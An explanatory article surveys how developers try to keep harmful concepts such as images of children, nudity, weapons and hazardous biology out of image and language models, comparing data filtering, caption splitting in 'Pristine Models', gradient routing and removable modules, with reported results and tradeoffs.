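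Creţu and colleagues measured both errors for images of children, which child-safety organisations recommend removing from datasets that also contain adult sexual content. The team considered filtering the sexual content instead, but found "child" narrower and less ambiguous than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition of a child covers paintings and partial views of a body as well as photographs. They tested more than 20 detectors, partly on a sample of nearly 10,000 captioned images of people, 1,675 of which showed a child. For each type of evidence, the table gives the detector that found the most:

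| Evidence used | Images of children found | Other images wrongly flagged | Flagged images that did show a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |

The third detector finds about 100 more images of children than the second, but it also wrongly flags about 2,000 more other images, roughly 20 for each additional image of a child. Some of these errors occur because it also looks for keywords inside longer words. The team warns that a search for "brat" will flag a caption containing "celebration". The detector still misses 6% of the images of children, which would be millions of images in a dataset of billions.

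Text filters also remove harmless data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of its target with a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it removes is harmless. It removes over 8% of the training data.

### Models trained without people or explicit images

The broadest filter removes every image of people from the training data. OpenAI trained a version of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, this way. According to Creţu and colleagues, its developers then could not get it to draw any people, harmful or benign. Such a model can't draw nudes, but it also can't illustrate an operation or a football match.

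Stable Diffusion 2 had a narrower filter, which removed training images that an automatic detector scored as explicit. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to prevent either images of children or pornography, since a model that can draw both might combine them. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, version 2.0 still produced about half as much nudity as version 1.4, perhaps because the detector missed some explicit images or the model combined harmless parts.

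Many users complained that Stable Diffusion 2 drew people badly. The best evidence for this comes from the developer, Stability AI, which wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get similar results. This supports the complaint but doesn't measure how well the model drew bodies. The model card for version 2.1, hosted by Microsoft, includes a warning that faces and people "may not be generated properly", but no comparison with version 1. Version 2 also had a different text encoder, so comparing it with version 1 can't isolate the filter's effect. That would take two models that differ only in their filtering, and no published comparison of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 seems to meet that standard.

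There is better evidence that filters change who remains in the data. OpenAI found that its DALL·E 2 filters for sexual and violent images could remove more images of women than of men. Every image had a caption, so the company could check this by counting words in the captions before and after filtering. The Decoder reports a drop of 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man". OpenAI then gave the rarer images more weight in training, which brought both words to within about 1% of their original level.

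Reweighting can correct the ratio between kinds of image in the training data, but it can't restore a kind that is missing. If a filter has removed every photograph of a mastectomy scar, giving more weight to portraits of women won't teach the model what such a scar looks like. For its next model, DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this kept more data and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

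### "Woman", "mother" and "playground"

Creţu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of the kind that Stable Diffusion 2 lacks. They trained generators with the Stable Diffusion 1 design from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, keeping the starting weights and data order the same. The datasets were CC3M, which has 2.3 million varied web images, and LAION-Face, which has 34 million images in which software had detected a face. The filter removed about 27% of each.

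The team then prompted every model 50 times with each of three words that often go with children, and people rated the results:

- With LAION-Face, filtering made it harder to get a playground from the prompt "playground". With CC3M it made no difference. The team's explanation is that a playground picture with a face in it usually shows a child, so the filter removed most of the playgrounds in LAION-Face, while CC3M also has pictures of empty ones.
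- Filtering did not make women or mothers harder to generate, and in some cases "mother" became easier. The remaining pictures of mothers contain fewer children, which may give the model less to learn.
- Mothers looked older after filtering on both datasets. With LAION-Face, women and mothers also looked more like paintings and less like photographs.

These changes barely affected a standard measure of image quality. The team also tried detectors with fewer false alarms. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more like paintings. On CC3M, however, the new filter made playgrounds harder to generate and mothers more stylised. Wrongly removed images therefore can't explain all the damage. Some occurs because the correctly removed images also showed mothers and playgrounds, the entanglement by correlation described earlier.

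The study concludes that filtering images of children gives only limited protection by itself. Its important result for entanglement is that a filter acts on whole images, so if an image shows the target and a neighbour together, the model loses that example of both.

### Pristine Models

A photograph of a rifle also teaches a model about shadows, metal and sand. Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, try to keep those lessons and confine the rifle to a part of the generator that they can delete. They do this by splitting the captions:

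1. A language model divides each caption in two. For a dark rifle lying on sand, one prompt is "An assault rifle" and the other is "A dark object resting on sand".
2. The software encodes the two prompts separately, so the encoding of the second contains no trace of the word "rifle".
3. Every attention layer has three branches, each with its own weights. The shared branch always receives the second prompt. The first prompt goes to the unsafe branch if the image shows a restricted concept, and otherwise to the safe branch.
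4. The layer adds the outputs of the two active branches to the representation *x* of the image:

$$x \leftarrow x + \Delta x_{\text{shared}} + \Delta x_{\text{safe or unsafe}}$$

5. After training, the developer removes the unsafe branch.

A small experiment with handwritten digits shows the intended effect. The digits 0–4 counted as safe and 5–9 as unsafe. The safe digits in the training data were all thin, while the unsafe ones were thin or thick. For a thick 9, the unsafe branch received "a digit 9" and the shared branch received "a thick digit". Without the unsafe branch, the model did not draw a 9, but it could draw a thick 3, which it had never seen, because it had learned thickness from the unsafe digits.

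The main experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The team treated 131 classes as safe, nearly all of them dogs and their relatives, and the other 869 as unsafe. They compared their model with one trained on everything ("full") and one trained only on the safe classes ("filtered"). FID and the prompt match, on a scale from 0 to 1, describe images of the safe classes:

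| Design and training | Safe class recognised | Unsafe class recognised | FID | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, full | 82% | 67% | 7.92 | 0.68 |
| U-Net, filtered | 80% | 2% | 10.72 | 0.48 |
| U-Net, Pristine | 81% | 0% | 8.35 | 0.63 |
| Transformer, full | 83% | 56% | 6.68 | 0.79 |
| Transformer, filtered | 79% | 0% | 8.23 | 0.63 |
| Transformer, Pristine | 91% | 0% | 7.32 | 0.75 |

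The Pristine models suppressed the unsafe classes as well as filtering did, and regained about three-quarters of the prompt match lost with filtering. A filtered transformer with about as many weights as the Pristine one did no better than the smaller filtered transformer, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain. Suppression mostly held when prompts described an unsafe object without naming it. For these prompts, the classifier recognised the object in 2.8% of the U-Net's images and 6.2% of the transformer's, compared with 32% and 40% for the full models.

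The same study provides the most direct evidence on whether it helps to separate concepts early. Rajan and colleagues replaced the full transformer's attention layers with three-branch ones and retrained it on all the original data. The classifier again recognised none of the unsafe classes, but 73% of the images the model made for unsafe prompts fell within the range of real photographs of those classes. The figure was 54% for the model with separate branches from the start and 60% for the filtered model, which had never seen such photographs. Separating the concepts late therefore seems to have left traces of the unsafe ones in the model, even with access to all the data. UCE, the closed-form edit, did worse than either approach when applied to the full U-Net. It reduced recognition of unsafe classes to 7%, but the prompt match fell to 0.31, below that of the filtered model.

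Dogs are easy to separate from everything else, though. In a harder test, the team chose 150 safe classes at random, so golden retrievers were safe and Labradors were not. The Pristine U-Net drew a recognisable safe class in 54% of images, compared with 55% for the filtered model and 71% for the full one. For the transformers, the figures were 39%, 25% and 57%. Image quality was still much better than with filtering, but the Pristine models were 17 or 18 points less accurate than the full ones. In the dog test, one had been one point behind and the other ahead. This is what one would expect if separation reduces accuracy more when the safe and unsafe classes are closely related, as anatomy plates and pornographic photographs are.

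Results on CC12M, a set of 12 million captioned web images, were also less clear-cut. The team restricted 11 categories, including guns, blades, children and copyrighted characters. When prompts asked for them, they appeared in 56% of the full model's images, 13% of the Pristine model's and 6% of the filtered model's. On a test of how well images follow harmless prompts, the Pristine model scored 82.3, compared with 79.3 for the filtered model and 84.2 for the full model. The Pristine model therefore regained more than half of the quality lost to filtering, but it produced restricted content more than twice as often as the filtered model. Rajan and colleagues name adult material as a possible target, but none of the 11 categories covers it.

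### Removable parts in language models

Researchers on language models had tried to confine knowledge to removable parts earlier, without splitting the text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do it by controlling which weights learn from which examples. Training normally computes a gradient, which gives the change in every weight that would reduce the error on the current example. Gradient routing multiplies this by a mask. In the simplest version, an example *z* changes the weight θⱼ by

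$$\Delta\theta_j = -\eta\; m_j(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

*L* is the error and η sets the size of the step. The mask *m*ⱼ(*z*) is 1 if the weight may learn from the example and 0 if it may not. A developer who wants to confine virology sets the mask to 0 outside a small region whenever the text is about viruses, and deletes that region after training. (Cloud and colleagues apply the mask to the outputs of layers. Shilov and colleagues apply it to the weights, as in the formula, and find that less knowledge escapes.)

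Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress each picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers, and routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the last 16. A decoder given only the last 16 numbers could redraw the digits 5–9 but produced almost the same image for all the others.

The separation was less clean in larger models. In one with 0.7 billion parameters, the team routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the region raised the prediction error by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. A little more training on web pages repaired most of this damage. After the team had also retrained the model on two of the biology texts, the error was still 0.18 above its original level for biology but only 0.03 above it for web pages.

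Routing's main advantage over filtering appears when labels are missing. A filter leaves every unlabelled example of the target in the data, and the whole model learns from it. With routing, the removable region has already learned the subject from labelled examples, so it also handles much of the unlabelled material, and the rest of the network learns less of it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left 20% of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the remaining model had learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

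Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Biology is harder to separate from medicine than English is from Spanish. They compared routing with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The routed model did worse on biology than either filtered model. On the related subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one, so it had learned some medicine while learning less of the biology in the same articles. Training needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. The removal was also hard to reverse. When the team trained the routed model on biology again, it took 350 steps to regain the ordinary model's level, as many as the strictly filtered model, whereas a model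 edited with RMU after training took 50.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In a model with 800 million parameters and full labels, removing modules worked about as well as filtering and took one training run instead of five. With half the labels removed, error on the forbidden subjects matched that of an ordinary model after an estimated 60% of its training for GRAM and 85% for filtering. A lower percentage means the model learned less about those subjects. GRAM also performed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

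Rajan and colleagues tested a similar design in their image generator, with a removable module for unsafe images but no split captions. This version drew the right dog in 85% of images, compared with 91% for the Pristine model, and drew an unsafe class in 1%. Splitting the captions therefore helped, but much of the separation came from giving the unsafe images their own weights.

Another method doesn't require deciding which facts belong to the target. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and made each of its roughly six million articles removable. Each layer has 500 neurons that are always active and 8,000 others, of which each article uses its own random set of 100. Two articles share an average of only 1.25 of these. Because other articles interfere little with an article's own neurons, the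 model first uses those neurons to learn facts that appear only in that article. Facts that many articles repeat accumulate in the always-active neurons.

Switching off an article's neurons removed the facts found only in that article and preserved the facts it shared with other articles, about as well as retraining without the article. Two methods that edit a finished model lost both kinds of fact at similar rates. However, switching off neurons only works for removal requests that match sources the developer defined before training, and Ghosal and colleagues describe other requests as an open problem.

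This design suits a target that comes from a few sources. Nudity appears in millions of images, so if each image were its own source, nudity would count as shared knowledge and stay in the model. A developer could define all pornography as one source, but removing it would then be much like leaving pornography out of the training data, and the model could probably still draw nudes from what it had learned from the other sources.

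### Which part of a nude is the nudity?

Anyone using these methods must first define the harmful part. For filtering and routing, it is a whole image, a document or a list of words. Pristine Models require a finer definition, because someone has to divide each caption. This is easy for a rifle on sand, where "rifle" names the restricted object and the other words describe things worth keeping. For ImageNet, Rajan and colleagues likewise instructed their language model to put the object's name in one prompt and its colour, markings and texture in the other.

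A nude does not divide this way. The object is a person, which is harmless, and the nudity is part of the person's appearance. For "a nude woman reclining on a sofa", the ImageNet rule would put the woman in the removable prompt and the bare skin in the shared one, which is nearly the opposite of what the developer wants. None of the obvious splits is satisfactory (the last column is a prediction, since nobody has tested these):

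| Removable prompt | Shared prompt | Likely result after removal |
|---|---|---|
| "A woman" | "A nude object reclining on a sofa" | The model keeps the nudity and gets worse at drawing women |
| "A nude woman" | "An object reclining on a sofa" | The nudity mostly goes, and the picture teaches little about bodies |
| "Nude" | "A woman reclining on a sofa" | The model may have learned that women on sofas are nude |

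The second split is the safest, but it gives up much of the advantage over filtering. In the nearest existing experiment, Rajan and colleagues trained on captions such as "a bronze teapot", with teapots restricted, and then prompted the model for bronze dogs and similar combinations. The dogs matched reference images better when "bronze" had been in the shared prompt (0.711) than when it had been in the removable one (0.681), so the split controls which attributes survive. Bronze is a convenient attribute, though, because the model can apply it to a dog without reproducing the teapot, whereas keeping bare skin also keeps much of the nudity.

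The third split has another problem that better wording won't solve. It divides only the caption, while the error on the whole picture trains both active branches. The shared branch may never receive the word "nude", but it still helps to produce pixels that show one. Rajan and colleagues say only that this branch has less incentive to learn the restricted concept, and the 13% leakage on CC12M suggests that it sometimes learns the concept anyway.

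Violence causes a different difficulty because it can be an interaction rather than a thing. For CC12M, the captions replace restricted things with labels such as "object_1" and leave the interactions between objects in the shared prompt. This works for a comic-book villain holding a handgun, because a developer can list both. In a picture of one person stabbing another, the rule would confine the knife but leave the attack in the shared branch.

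Labelling whole images avoids having to divide captions, but every anatomy plate needs a label. If a plate is labelled as a nude, the model loses what it would have learned from it, just as if the plate had been filtered out of the training data. If it is labelled as safe, the permanent part of the model learns to draw naked bodies. Researchers who work on text acknowledge the same limit. Cloud and colleagues note that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and Roland and colleagues write that with enough overlap "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

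Unlike ordinary erasure, modules let a developer give each user a different model. GRAM's four modules give 16 combinations from a single training run, and the modules still worked when several were active together. A developer could in principle put medical nudity in one module and pornography in another, give hospitals the first, and give the public neither. People would still have to agree on the labels, and the hospital's version could probably draw nudes that aren't medical. A developer might accept that risk for a hospital because its staff have a legitimate need and the developer knows who they are.
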